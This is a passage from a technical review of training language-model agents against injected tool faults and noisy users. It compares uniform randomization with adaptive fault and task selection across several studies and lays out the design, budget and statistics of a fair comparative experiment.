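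Skills also carried over from one type of training disturbance to another. On questions with misleading tool information, the model trained on clean examples scored 18.8%. Training on only text disturbances and confusing tools raised this to 23.0%, and including misleading information in a training set of the same size raised it to 30.3%. More than a third of the gain therefore came without practice on the type being tested, and this kind of transfer helps uniform randomization.

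The main comparison doesn't include a model trained with adaptive selection, so it can't show whether choosing disturbances by the model's results would do better. The scores also don't show how much adaptive selection could have helped. The model trained on clean examples got about 40% of the disturbed questions right, but it answered each one only once, with no randomness in its output. It might have a 40% chance on every question, in which case nearly every random draw is informative, or it might always solve two fifths of them and never solve the rest, in which case almost no draws are.

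### Is retrying the right lesson?

The benchmark gives full credit for repeating the right call after any of the six runtime errors, including an authorization error, which in real use often lasts until somebody changes the account's permissions. A model that retries after every error does well on this test but could do badly where most errors are permanent.

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, estimated how common permanent failures are. They collected bug reports and code changes from 1,774 public projects that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between language models and tools. A language model sorted 57,240 discussion threads by type of failure and how long it lasted. Of the 13,824 failures whose duration it could classify, 91.3% were permanent, 8.0% came and went, and under 1% cleared by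 themselves. The researchers acknowledge that bug reports overstate the share of permanent failures, because people rarely report an error that disappears on the next call.

They then drew faults at random with these frequencies and injected them into agents working on 25 tasks. The agents used two open models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, in three software frameworks. The average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, a loss of 60%. The larger model did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one. No fault reached the agent in 55 of the 450 runs that were meant to contain faults, and excluding those runs raises the loss to 67%.

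This experiment involved no training, but its fault list differs from the evenly drawn one. Explicit error messages make up 71% of the list, and permanent explicit errors alone make up two thirds of it. An agent trained on equal shares of six errors that always clear would learn to retry, while one trained on Iannillo and colleagues' frequencies would learn to look for another way or report the problem. Switching from equal weights to frequencies taken from logs might therefore change the agent's behavior more than adding adaptive selection would.

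### Raising the noise as the agent copes

Chen and colleagues trained agents on longer customer-service tasks, with up to 100 turns each. Their method, NoisyAgent, uses a second language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to inject two kinds of noise. A simulated user may be vague, change their mind or add irrelevant details, and a tool may return an error, a truncated reply, or wrong or unnecessary information.

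In NoisyAgent, the agent makes many attempts at each task in parallel. The share of attempts run with noise starts at zero and never exceeds half. Training uses GSPO, which, like the related algorithm GRPO, compares attempts at the same task with one another. NoisyAgent makes these comparisons separately for attempts with and without noise.

Suppose the trip agent succeeds in 12 of 16 clean attempts and 4 of 16 noisy ones. Each attempt's weight in the update is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

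| | Weight if all 32 attempts form one group | Weight if noisy and clean attempts form separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| Clean success | +1.00 | +0.58 |
| Clean failure | −1.00 | −1.73 |
| Noisy success | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Noisy failure | −1.00 | −0.58 |

If clean and noisy attempts share one group, the weights of the clean attempts sum to +8 and those of the noisy attempts to −8. The update would then discourage much of what the agent does under noise simply because noise makes success less likely. With separate groups, each group's weights sum to zero, and a success under noise gets three times the weight of a success without it.

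The method uses the same training attempts to set the noise level. It subtracts the success rate under noise from the success rate without it. When the difference is below 0.05, the method treats the agent as having adapted and raises both the difficulty of the noise and the share of attempts that are noisy. It needs no separate scoring runs, so s in the break-even rule is zero.

The method adapts the amount of noise to the agent's results, but it doesn't choose individual faults. In the 20-step trip, it would set how often tool calls fail, but which calls fail would be random. The paper's main text describes raising the level separately for each type of noise, while an appendix describes a single overall level. If each type has its own level, the agent gets more and harder noise of the types it already handles well, while the types that hurt it most stay mild. A selector that looks for failures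 would instead increase the types that hurt it most.

An absolute gap of 0.05 is also an odd test of whether an agent has adapted to noise when the agent seldom succeeds. On the benchmark's travel-booking tasks, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model succeeded 1.75% of the time without noise and 0.75% with it. Noise eliminated more than half of its successes, but the gap was only one percentage point. On food-delivery tasks, its success rates were 13.75% and 11.75%. If the training noise was about as harmful as the test noise, the untrained model already met the condition for more noise in both cases. Dividing one success rate by the other, as Rabanser and colleagues do, would avoid the problem.

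The measured gap also varies by chance. Each update uses 64 attempts at each of 32 tasks according to the main text, but 32 attempts at each of 16 tasks according to the appendix. With half of the attempts noisy and success rates near 20%, the standard error of the gap is about 2 points using the main text's figures and 3.5 points using the appendix's, and the threshold is 5 points. Unless the method averages over several updates, chance will sometimes cause it to raise the noise too early or too late.

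### How much did the schedule add?

Chen and colleagues compared NoisyAgent with models trained only on clean tasks, using GRPO and two related algorithms, DAPO and GSPO. The tests covered three domains from each of two benchmarks, with Qwen3 models of 8 and 32 billion parameters. On noisy tasks, NoisyAgent beat clean training with GSPO, its own base algorithm, in all 12 combinations of model and domain, by an average of 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.7 for the larger one. On clean tasks it also led in all 12, by 1.3 and 1.8 points on average. This is fairly good evidence that training against noise helps, but it doesn't show whether adaptive selection helps, because the baselines were trained without any noise.

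The evidence about the schedule comes from one domain and one model. The researchers removed parts of the method and tested Qwen3-8B on the food-delivery tasks:

| Training | Success on noisy tasks | Success on clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| Clean attempts only | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| Half-noisy mix, fixed noise difficulty | 20.00% | 21.50% |
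| Full method, noise raised as the gap closes | 21.50% | 22.25% |

The full method gained 5.5 points over clean training on noisy tasks, of which fixed noise achieved 4.0 and the schedule added 1.5. The scores come in steps of a quarter of a point, which fits 100 tasks attempted four times each, or 400 trials. If so, the difference between two scores near 20% has a standard error of nearly 3 points, about twice the schedule's contribution. Confirming a gain that small would take several thousand trials per method.

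Even the 4.0-point gain from fixed noise is only about 1.5 standard errors, and the full 5.5-point gain is about 2. These estimates are rough because repeated attempts at one task aren't independent. They also leave out differences between training runs, for which the paper gives no error bars. The 12 consistent leads in the main comparison are much stronger evidence that noise helps than this table is, but no comparable set of results supports the schedule.

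The experiment also has no fixed schedule as a control, so even if the 1.5 points are real, they could come from raising the noise gradually rather than from responding to the agent's progress.

Mixing clean and noisy attempts mattered far more than the schedule. When every attempt had noise, the agent lost most of its gains from training, even on clean tasks. This version differs from the others in more than one way, because without clean attempts there is no gap between clean and noisy attempts to measure, and the paper doesn't explain how it set the noise level. But it scored 6.75 points below the mix with fixed noise, a difference of about 2.6 standard errors, while the schedule's contribution was half a standard error.

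Zhou and colleagues found no such harm when they replaced every clean example with a disturbed one. A likely reason is that their tasks are shorter and easier. Their model answers short questions and gets about two thirds of the clean ones right, so many disturbed attempts still succeed. Chen and colleagues' untrained agent succeeds on about one delivery task in eight. Adding noise to all its attempts probably leaves many tasks with no successes, and the algorithm learns nothing from a group of attempts that all have the same result. The same thing happened to the robots that trained uniformly on the full range of physics and never learned to push a box.

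The two training methods also seem to have taught different habits. Zhou and colleagues' model made more tool calls after an error. On Chen and colleagues' noisy retail tasks, their 8-billion-parameter agent made fewer calls than the agent trained on clean tasks (11.4 per task compared with 13.7) and wrote replies about twice as long. Chen and colleagues' agent solved 23 retail tasks under noise that the untrained model didn't. In 78% of those, the untrained model had collected all the information it needed but failed to carry out the final action.

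All of these scores may be inflated, because the training tasks may overlap with the test tasks. The main text describes the training tasks as synthetic, but the appendix lists the domains of the two test benchmarks as their source. Any overlap should affect the comparison between methods less than the scores themselves, because all of the methods trained on the same tasks.

The comparison is small because each run takes so much computation. A run of 100 updates took three to five days on 32 H800 GPUs for the smaller model and on 64 for the larger one. One run with the smaller model therefore used roughly 2,300 to 3,800 GPU-hours, and the table above required at least four such runs.

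### Choosing training problems instead of faults

Choosing which math problem a model practices next is the same kind of decision as choosing a fault, so learnability and the break-even rule apply unchanged.

*Manifold Bandits* (McKenzie, Hansen and Wang, 2026) reports one of the better-controlled comparisons. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base with GSPO and GRPO on DAPO-Math-17K, a set of about 17,000 math problems. They compared their own method, Bayesian Manifold Curriculum, which groups related problems into a tree, with uniform sampling and three other methods. The methods differed only in how they chose problems, and all used the same starting model, reward, settings and number of attempts per problem. The last column below describes the 8-billion-parameter model trained with GSPO, which the researchers treat as their main case.

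| Method | How it picks problems | Problems with mixed results | Held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | Evenly at random | Baseline | Did well on AIME 2025, a math competition |
| Dynamic sampling | Draws at random and discards problems with identical results | All of them, by construction | Poor on Chinese math and science questions |
| Difficulty only | Favors problems whose past results were mixed | About 40% more than uniform | Better than dynamic sampling on those tests |
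| Tree only | Spreads choices over types of problem and ignores results | About the same as uniform | Best on none |
| Bayesian Manifold Curriculum | Uses both past results and type | About 40% more than uniform | Strong on graduate-level science, mixed on English math |

As intended, the adaptive methods raised the share of problems that contributed to an update by about 40%, and the model's accuracy on the training problems rose faster. They took only slightly more time than uniform sampling, especially with the larger model, because the attempts that train the model also provide the information these methods need about each problem. Dynamic sampling took much longer because it has to replace every problem it discards.

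No method performed best across the held-out tests. Under the break-even rule, 40% more useful problems with no scoring overhead should be a clear gain. But the rule counts all useful rollouts equally. McKenzie and colleagues argue that they aren't interchangeable, because a problem can be of the right difficulty and still teach something the test doesn't measure.

They tested this with two versions of their method, one favoring training problems that resemble AIME 2024 and the other favoring problems that resemble the whole set of held-out tests. Both versions kept about the same share of useful problems as the original method and learned the training set about as fast. Favoring AIME-like problems improved scores on English competition math, while favoring the broader mix improved scores on Chinese math and some other tests. They warn that this isn't a proper held-out test because the exam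 questions influenced which problems the model practiced, although the model never trained on the exam questions themselves.

Dynamic sampling gave weak results because the original code keeps acceptable problems in order of arrival and skips the excess when a batch is full, which tends to remove the less common types. A fault selector that ranks single faults could have a similar problem. If 80 of the trip agent's 120 faults were ordinary server errors and five were expired credentials, the selector could fill its batches with useful server errors, and the agent would seldom practice handling expired credentials.

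Adaptive sampling also saved Mahrooghi and colleagues many training steps on math problems, but their models' final scores were only slightly higher than with ordinary training. It seems to save steps more reliably than it raises the final score, so it is most useful when training has to stop early.

### Borrowing evidence from related problems

The tree in McKenzie and colleagues' method addresses the main obstacle to adaptive fault selection, which is the number of rollouts needed to score a large fault space. To build the tree, the method runs each problem through the model once, records the model's internal representation of it, and groups similar representations into nested clusters. A result on one problem then changes the estimate for its whole cluster, including problems the method hasn't tried recently.

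For each problem, the method stores an estimate μ of how mixed the results will be, an uncertainty σ, and a weight λ for the evidence so far. After a new measurement y, it calculates

surprise: z = (y − μ)/σ

reduced weight: λ′ = λ × exp(−z²)

new estimate: (λ′μ + y)/(λ′ + 1)

Suppose the scale runs from 0 (identical results) to 1 (half successes and half failures), and a problem has μ = 0.8, σ = 0.4 and λ = 4. A measurement of 0.6 is unsurprising, so it moves the estimate only to 0.75. A measurement of 0 is two σ away, so the old evidence gets almost no weight and the estimate falls to 0.05. The method can therefore drop a problem as soon as the model masters it.

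A run of luck could produce the same result, so the method raises the uncertainty after a surprise, here from 0.4 to about 1.2. To pick a problem, it draws a random value from each cluster's estimated range, moves into the cluster with the highest value, and repeats this within that cluster until one problem remains. The value drawn for a highly uncertain problem will sometimes be high, so the method will probably try that problem again. The full version uses a variant of these formulas that keeps the estimates between 0 and 1.

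To check whether the clusters are meaningful, the researchers measured how much of the variation in the estimates the tree explains. The tree explained more than random groupings of the same sizes did, including in runs where it had no part in choosing problems. The share it explained was still modest, so results on one problem are only a weak guide to results on its neighbors.

The method would need a change before it could choose faults, because it clusters problems by their text. The trip agent reads the same request whether a timeout comes at step 7 or an authorization error at step 12, so all 120 faults would fall into one cluster. A trainer could instead build the tree from written descriptions of the faults. It is an open question whether sharing results between timeouts at neighboring steps would then help as much as sharing them between similar math problems.

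### Practicing what makes other tasks learnable

Adaptive methods that score a task by recent results get no useful information from a task the agent has never completed. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) address this in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* by using a language model to advise on which of 256 goals the agent should practice. The agent itself is a smaller network, not a language model. It learns the survival game Craftax by reinforcement learning and receives each goal as text, such as "place a furnace".

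The paper first divides the value of practicing a goal into three parts: progress on that goal, immediate improvement on other goals, and the effect on how well the agent will learn later. Learning progress, the usual score, estimates only the first. It is the best guide only if all goals matter equally, practice on one never affects another, and practice now has no effect on later learning. None of these conditions holds in a game where an agent needs a pickaxe before it can mine stone.

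Before training, the language model reads descriptions of the goals and draws a graph in which each arrow has a weight between 0 and 1, showing how much learning one goal helps with another. The method multiplies the weights along the strongest path to a target and reduces the result for longer paths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the arrow from collecting wood to making a pickaxe has a weight of 0.9, the arrow from the pickaxe to the furnace has a weight of 0.8, and each step multiplies the result by another 0.9. The pickaxe is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 toward the furnace, and collecting wood is worth 0.9² × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.58. When the agent makes progress on collecting wood, it practices that goal more because wood leads to the furnace, even if it has never placed a furnace. A second graph estimates when the agent has enough basic skills to benefit from practicing a hard goal directly.

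When a single goal was the target, the full method succeeded far more often than learning progress alone after about 1.5 billion steps. These are average success rates over five training runs:

| Target | Learning progress alone | With the language model's graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 2% | 44% |
| Hold 64 pieces of wood | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 79% |

On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, both methods finished with similar scores, but the full method learned faster. The methods without the graph of which goals help which, including uniform selection, never collected 64 pieces of wood or placed a furnace by the end of training, so the margins over uniform selection on those two targets are 17 and 79 points. Practicing only the target also ended in complete failure on all four targets. Results varied a lot across only five runs, but a margin of 79 points is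 too large to be explained by that variation.

In a control run, the researchers shuffled the labels on the graph so that its advice no longer matched the goals. Some of the benefit remained, but this is only weak evidence against the advice, because in the successful runs they examined, the shuffled graph happened to favor a real prerequisite, such as the wooden pickaxe.

The results were less dramatic when all 256 goals counted equally. Learning progress still beat uniform selection, with and without the language model's help. It also beat a rule that favors goals of intermediate difficulty. The graphs helped early in learning but added little by the end, unless the agent could use behavior learned for one goal while pursuing another. In that case, its average success rate was 31.3% with the graphs and 25.5% without them.

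The study is stronger evidence for adaptive selection than the Craftax experiments that chose levels, in which the older methods gained little or did worse. Choosing a goal changes what the agent is rewarded for, while choosing a level changes only the map. Faults are somewhere in between, because injecting a timeout changes the agent's situation at a known step, but the reward still depends on the whole trip.

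Part of the approach could carry over to the trip agent. A language model could judge, without any rollouts, that surviving a timeout and surviving a garbled reply are both steps toward surviving one right after the other. That would make s close to zero for 7,140 pairs, which no rollout-based method could do. But its judgments would be guesses about how the agent learns, and a fault that no one expects to be hard would get no extra practice.

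### Adaptive sampling in a large training run

Developers of larger agents have begun to use adaptive selection as one of many training techniques. *UI-Mate* (Tencent Hy Frontier Team, 2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that operates a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Its training chooses tasks partly according to the mix of applications in the whole collection and partly from application areas where the model is weak, meaning its recent success rate there is below the overall rate by a set amount. If the overall rate is 50% and the set amount is 10 points, spreadsheets at 35% would get extra practice, but web browsing at 45% wouldn't.

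Several safeguards limit the effect of bad measurements. The sampler skips areas with too few recent attempts or too many environment errors, caps the number of extra tasks per area, and returns to the ordinary mix when it finds no weak area. Within a weak area, it favors tasks that the agent sometimes completes, because a low success rate could come from impossible tasks.

The model scored 77.0% on a revised version of OSWorld, a standard test of desktop use. That score doesn't isolate the sampler's contribution, because it reflects the entire training system, including new data, a new way of assigning credit to steps and supervised training before reinforcement learning.

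*UI-Mate*'s sampler discards attempts that failed because the environment broke down, so that a crashed application isn't counted as a weakness of the agent. An injected timeout looks like the same kind of breakdown. A trainer who combined this sampler with fault injection would have to label every injected fault, or the sampler would discard the failures that the faults were meant to cause.

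## What would a fair experiment look like?

An experiment could settle the question for the trip agent if it separated effects that earlier comparisons combined, such as NoisyAgent's rising noise and its response to the agent's progress. Suppose a developer trains the agent with GRPO, injects at most one of the 120 faults per run, and varies only the rule for choosing faults.

### Seven ways to train the same agent

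| Arm | How the trainer chooses faults | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | Never injects one | | |
| Untuned uniform | One fault in every run, all 120 equally likely, default settings | No faults | Any practice with faults |
| Tuned uniform | The best of several fixed distributions | Untuned uniform | A better distribution |
| Uniform with clean runs | The tuned distribution, but half the runs have no fault | Tuned uniform | Mixing in clean runs |
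| Fixed schedule | Half clean runs, and a mix of faults that changes by a plan written beforehand | Uniform with clean runs | Changing the mix over time |
| Adaptive selection | Half clean runs, and faults chosen from the agent's results | Fixed schedule | Responding to results |
| Recorded sequence | Gives a new agent the exact runs that an earlier adaptive run chose | Adaptive selection | Responding to this agent's own results |

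The last arm is necessary because a fixed schedule can lose just because it was badly chosen. During each adaptive run, the trainer saves the task, the fault and the order of every training run. A new agent then starts from the same model with a different random seed and trains on that list, regardless of its own results. If the first agent mastered timeouts by update 30 and the selector moved on, the new agent will also stop getting timeouts at update 30, even if it needs them until update 45.

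Each adaptive run supplies the fault list for one control run, which trains a new agent on that list. The control should get as many training runs as the adaptive agent trained on, with none added to replace the scoring runs it skips. If the new agent ends up as good as the first, the gain came from the mix or order of the faults, and a developer could reuse the list without measuring anything. If it does clearly worse, matching the faults to the agent's own progress helped. None of the comparisons in the earlier sections included this control.

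### Equal tuning and equal budgets

Tuning alone can make one method appear better than another. If a developer tries ten equally good settings and measures each with a standard error of 1.5 points, the highest-scoring one will look about 2.3 points better than it is, on average. With 100 settings, the overestimate grows to about 3.8 points. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, call this maximization bias. They recommend, at a minimum, testing the same number of settings for every method. For example, a method with two parameters might be tested with three values of one and two of the other, to match six values for a method with one parameter. They also recommend, as part of that minimum, rerunning the chosen setting with fresh random seeds and reporting only the new results.

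Published comparisons seldom give every method the same number of tuning runs. In JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues used 60 runs for their new method, Sampling for Learnability, 90 for level replay and 270 for ACCEL. This imbalance favored the older methods, so it doesn't explain why they lost. But if a new method had 270 runs and its baseline had 60, a win for the new method would be suspect.

For the trip agent, the experiment could try ten settings for every arm except untuned uniform. The tuned uniform arms can use theirs to vary the learning rate, the fault severity and which faults to leave out. The adaptive arm has to divide its ten between the learning rate and the selector. Using one learning rate for all arms would be simpler, but the maze reruns suggest that this favors whichever method the developer tuned it for. The tuning tasks must also differ from the test tasks.

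All arms except the recorded-sequence control get the same number of model calls. Calls in scoring runs, discarded runs and runs by any second agent count toward that number. Counting runs instead would be misleading, because an agent that gives up after a timeout at step 3 makes far fewer calls than one that finishes the trip. Patterson and colleagues prefer step budgets to episode budgets for a similar reason.

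The developer should test the final model from each run, not the best one saved along the way. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found that switching from final to maximum scores on one set of Atari games changed the results by more than the actual difference between the algorithms.

### How many test trials?

NoisyAgent's schedule appeared to raise success under noise from 20.0% to 21.5%. To detect a difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂, each arm needs about

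n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent trials. Here z₁ is 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and z₂ is 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The squared sum is 7.85, the bracket is 0.160 + 0.169, and the squared difference is 0.000225, so n is roughly 11,500. That is nearly 30 times the 400 or so trials that seem to lie behind each NoisyAgent score.

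Testing both agents on the same tasks reduces this number, because a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that comparing scores task by task removes the shared part of the variation. The bracket in the formula becomes

σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the two terms it had before, and ρ is the correlation between the two agents' results on the same task. When the two success rates are close, pairing multiplies n by about 1 − ρ.

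Luck keeps ρ well below 1, because an agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks. One agent solved 23.9% of them on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points between repeats. If every task had been equally hard for it, the standard deviation would have been 1.9 points. The squares of these figures suggest that about half of the variation came from luck within tasks and half from differences between tasks. Even if exactly the same tasks were hard for two agents, ρ would be only about 0.5, and pairing would cut the 11,500 trials to about 5,700.

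Adding more tasks is better than repeating a small set many times. Suppose the gap between the two agents' success rates has a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks. Detecting an average gap of 1.5 points then takes at least 350 tasks, however often the agents repeat them. With 1,000 tasks, nine attempts per agent on each task would be enough.

Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes the model's output less random, doesn't solve the problem either. Bjarnason and colleagues set it to zero and still saw scores vary by several points between repeats. Miller warns that lowering it also changes the behavior under study.

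### How many training runs?

The 11,500 trials would show that one trained model is better than another, but not that one training method is better. Training the same way twice gives two different models, and more tests of the two models being compared can't show how much models trained the same way differ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, calls a result from a single training seed "an anecdote".

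Let S be the standard deviation of final scores among training runs of one method, and Δ the difference to detect. Each arm needs about 2 × 7.85 × (S/Δ)² training runs, or one or two more when that number is small. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains this kind of calculation for reinforcement learning.

| Spread between training runs, S | Runs per arm to detect 1.5 points | Runs per arm to detect 5 points |
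|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 17 | 3 |
| 3 points | 64 | 7 |

Neither of the two experiments that trained language-model agents against faults reported S. In *JaxUED*, S on mazes was 5 to 9 points for uniform randomization and the replay methods, so 3 points may be optimistic.

One NoisyAgent run took 2,300 to 3,800 GPU-hours, so 17 runs in each of seven arms would take roughly 270,000 to 450,000 GPU-hours. A developer should probably plan to detect a difference of 5 points rather than 1.5, which would take seven runs per arm and 110,000 to 190,000 GPU-hours if S is 3. Using a smaller model would reduce this further, as would dropping the no-fault and untuned arms, which aren't needed to compare adaptive selection with a good baseline.

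### Which faults to test on

The experiment should test each trained model on the same tasks without faults and with three sets of faults. The first set draws faults at the frequencies found in logs of real tool calls, to estimate performance in use. The second contains the faults each model handles worst, chosen in some runs and scored in separate ones. The third contains fault types that no arm of the experiment trained or tuned on, such as a truncated reply or an out-of-date price.

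One method can win on the first set and lose on the second. Suppose 5% of real faults are of a rare kind, with these invented success rates:

| | Uniform | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Common faults | 97% | 95% |
| Rare faults | 60% | 80% |
| All faults at real frequencies | 95.2% | 94.3% |

Uniform randomization is almost a point better in ordinary use, and adaptive selection is 20 points better on the rare faults. Either could do better on unseen fault types, because adaptive selection may have taught the agent to recover from harder situations, or it may have concentrated practice on too few faults to teach much of general use. Rankings also changed between the two kinds of terrain in Gilewicz and colleagues' robot experiment, so the developer should name the main test before training begins.

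The worst-case set is unreliable when success rates are low. If the agent survives each fault 21% of the time and the developer runs each fault ten times, about 11 of the 120 faults will show no successes by chance, and the apparent worst six will be an arbitrary choice among them. Pooling the faults into 24 groups, by error type and quarter of the trip, gives 50 runs per group with the same 1,200 total runs and reduces the standard error of each success rate from about 13 points to 6. But a group's success rate can hide a single fatal fault.

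### Reporting the result

The main result should be the difference between two arms, with a 95% interval for that difference, because two separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is real. The developer can compute the interval with a bootstrap, by drawing seven runs with replacement from the seven in each arm, taking the difference in average score, and repeating this thousands of times. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences. Agarwal and colleagues checked these intervals against up to 200 training runs of one algorithm. Intervals from three runs were too narrow and those from ten were about right, so an interval from seven may be slightly too narrow.

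Drawing individual test attempts instead would treat thousands of attempts by seven models as if they came from thousands of models. Similar mistakes are common in tests of language models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, an October 2026 paper, cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Software such as *evalci* (2026) handles paired tasks and repeated attempts.

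Agarwal and colleagues' performance profile suits this experiment better than the interquartile mean, which they favor because it is less sensitive to outliers. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of scores before averaging. Applied to scores on individual faults, it would discard the faults the agent handles worst, which are the main reason for trying adaptive selection. The performance profile plots the share of results above each possible score, so a group of neglected faults stays visible.

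Seven arms allow 21 pairwise comparisons, and if all the methods were equally good, about one would look significant by chance at the 5% level. The developer could instead plan only three, comparing adaptive selection with the fixed schedule, with the recorded sequence, and with uniform randomization that includes clean runs. Testing each at a third of the 5% level keeps the overall rate of false alarms below 5%, but takes about a third more training runs to have the same chance of detecting a real difference.

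Two methods may still differ even if the experiment detects no difference. The developer can decide beforehand that a gap under, say, 2 points doesn't matter, and call the methods equivalent only if the whole interval for the difference falls between −2 and +2. Another useful check is to test the same models twice and run the full analysis on the two sets of scores. If it finds a difference, something is wrong with the analysis.

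### A cheap pilot

Before running most of this experiment, a developer can use a pilot to find out whether adaptive selection could help. The developer draws 100 combinations of task and fault at random, runs the agent eight times on each, and counts a fault as informative if the agent survives it in two to six of the eight runs. This rule counts as informative 93% of faults with a true success rate of one half, and fewer than 1% of faults that the agent survives 99% of the time.

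The resulting share estimates f in the break-even rule. The table assumes a selector that uses a third of its budget for scoring.

| Informative faults out of 100 | 95% interval for f | Largest possible gain, 1/f | Hit rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% to 11% | 20 times | 0.08 |
| 17 | 11% to 26% | 6 times | 0.26 |
| 50 | 40% to 60% | 2 times | 0.75 |

If 50 faults are informative, the selector would have to be right three times in four to match uniform randomization, so it isn't worth building. If only 5 or 17 are, the developer can use the same runs to get a rough estimate of the selector's hit rate, by picking faults based on only the first four attempts at each and then checking how many of the picked faults have mixed results in the other four.

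The success rate shows why f is low. If the agent nearly always fails, most faults are too hard, and the first thing to try is a fixed distribution of milder faults. If it nearly always succeeds, adaptive selection can help mainly on the worst faults.

Because f changes as the agent learns, the developer should repeat the pilot on models saved early, midway and late in a uniform training run, using the same 100 combinations. The three rounds take 2,400 runs, about 1% to 5% of what one NoisyAgent training run used. They also show how quickly scores go out of date. If a fault's success rate midway is a poor predictor of its rate late in training, a selector would have to rescore its faults often and would spend more than a third of its budget on scoring.
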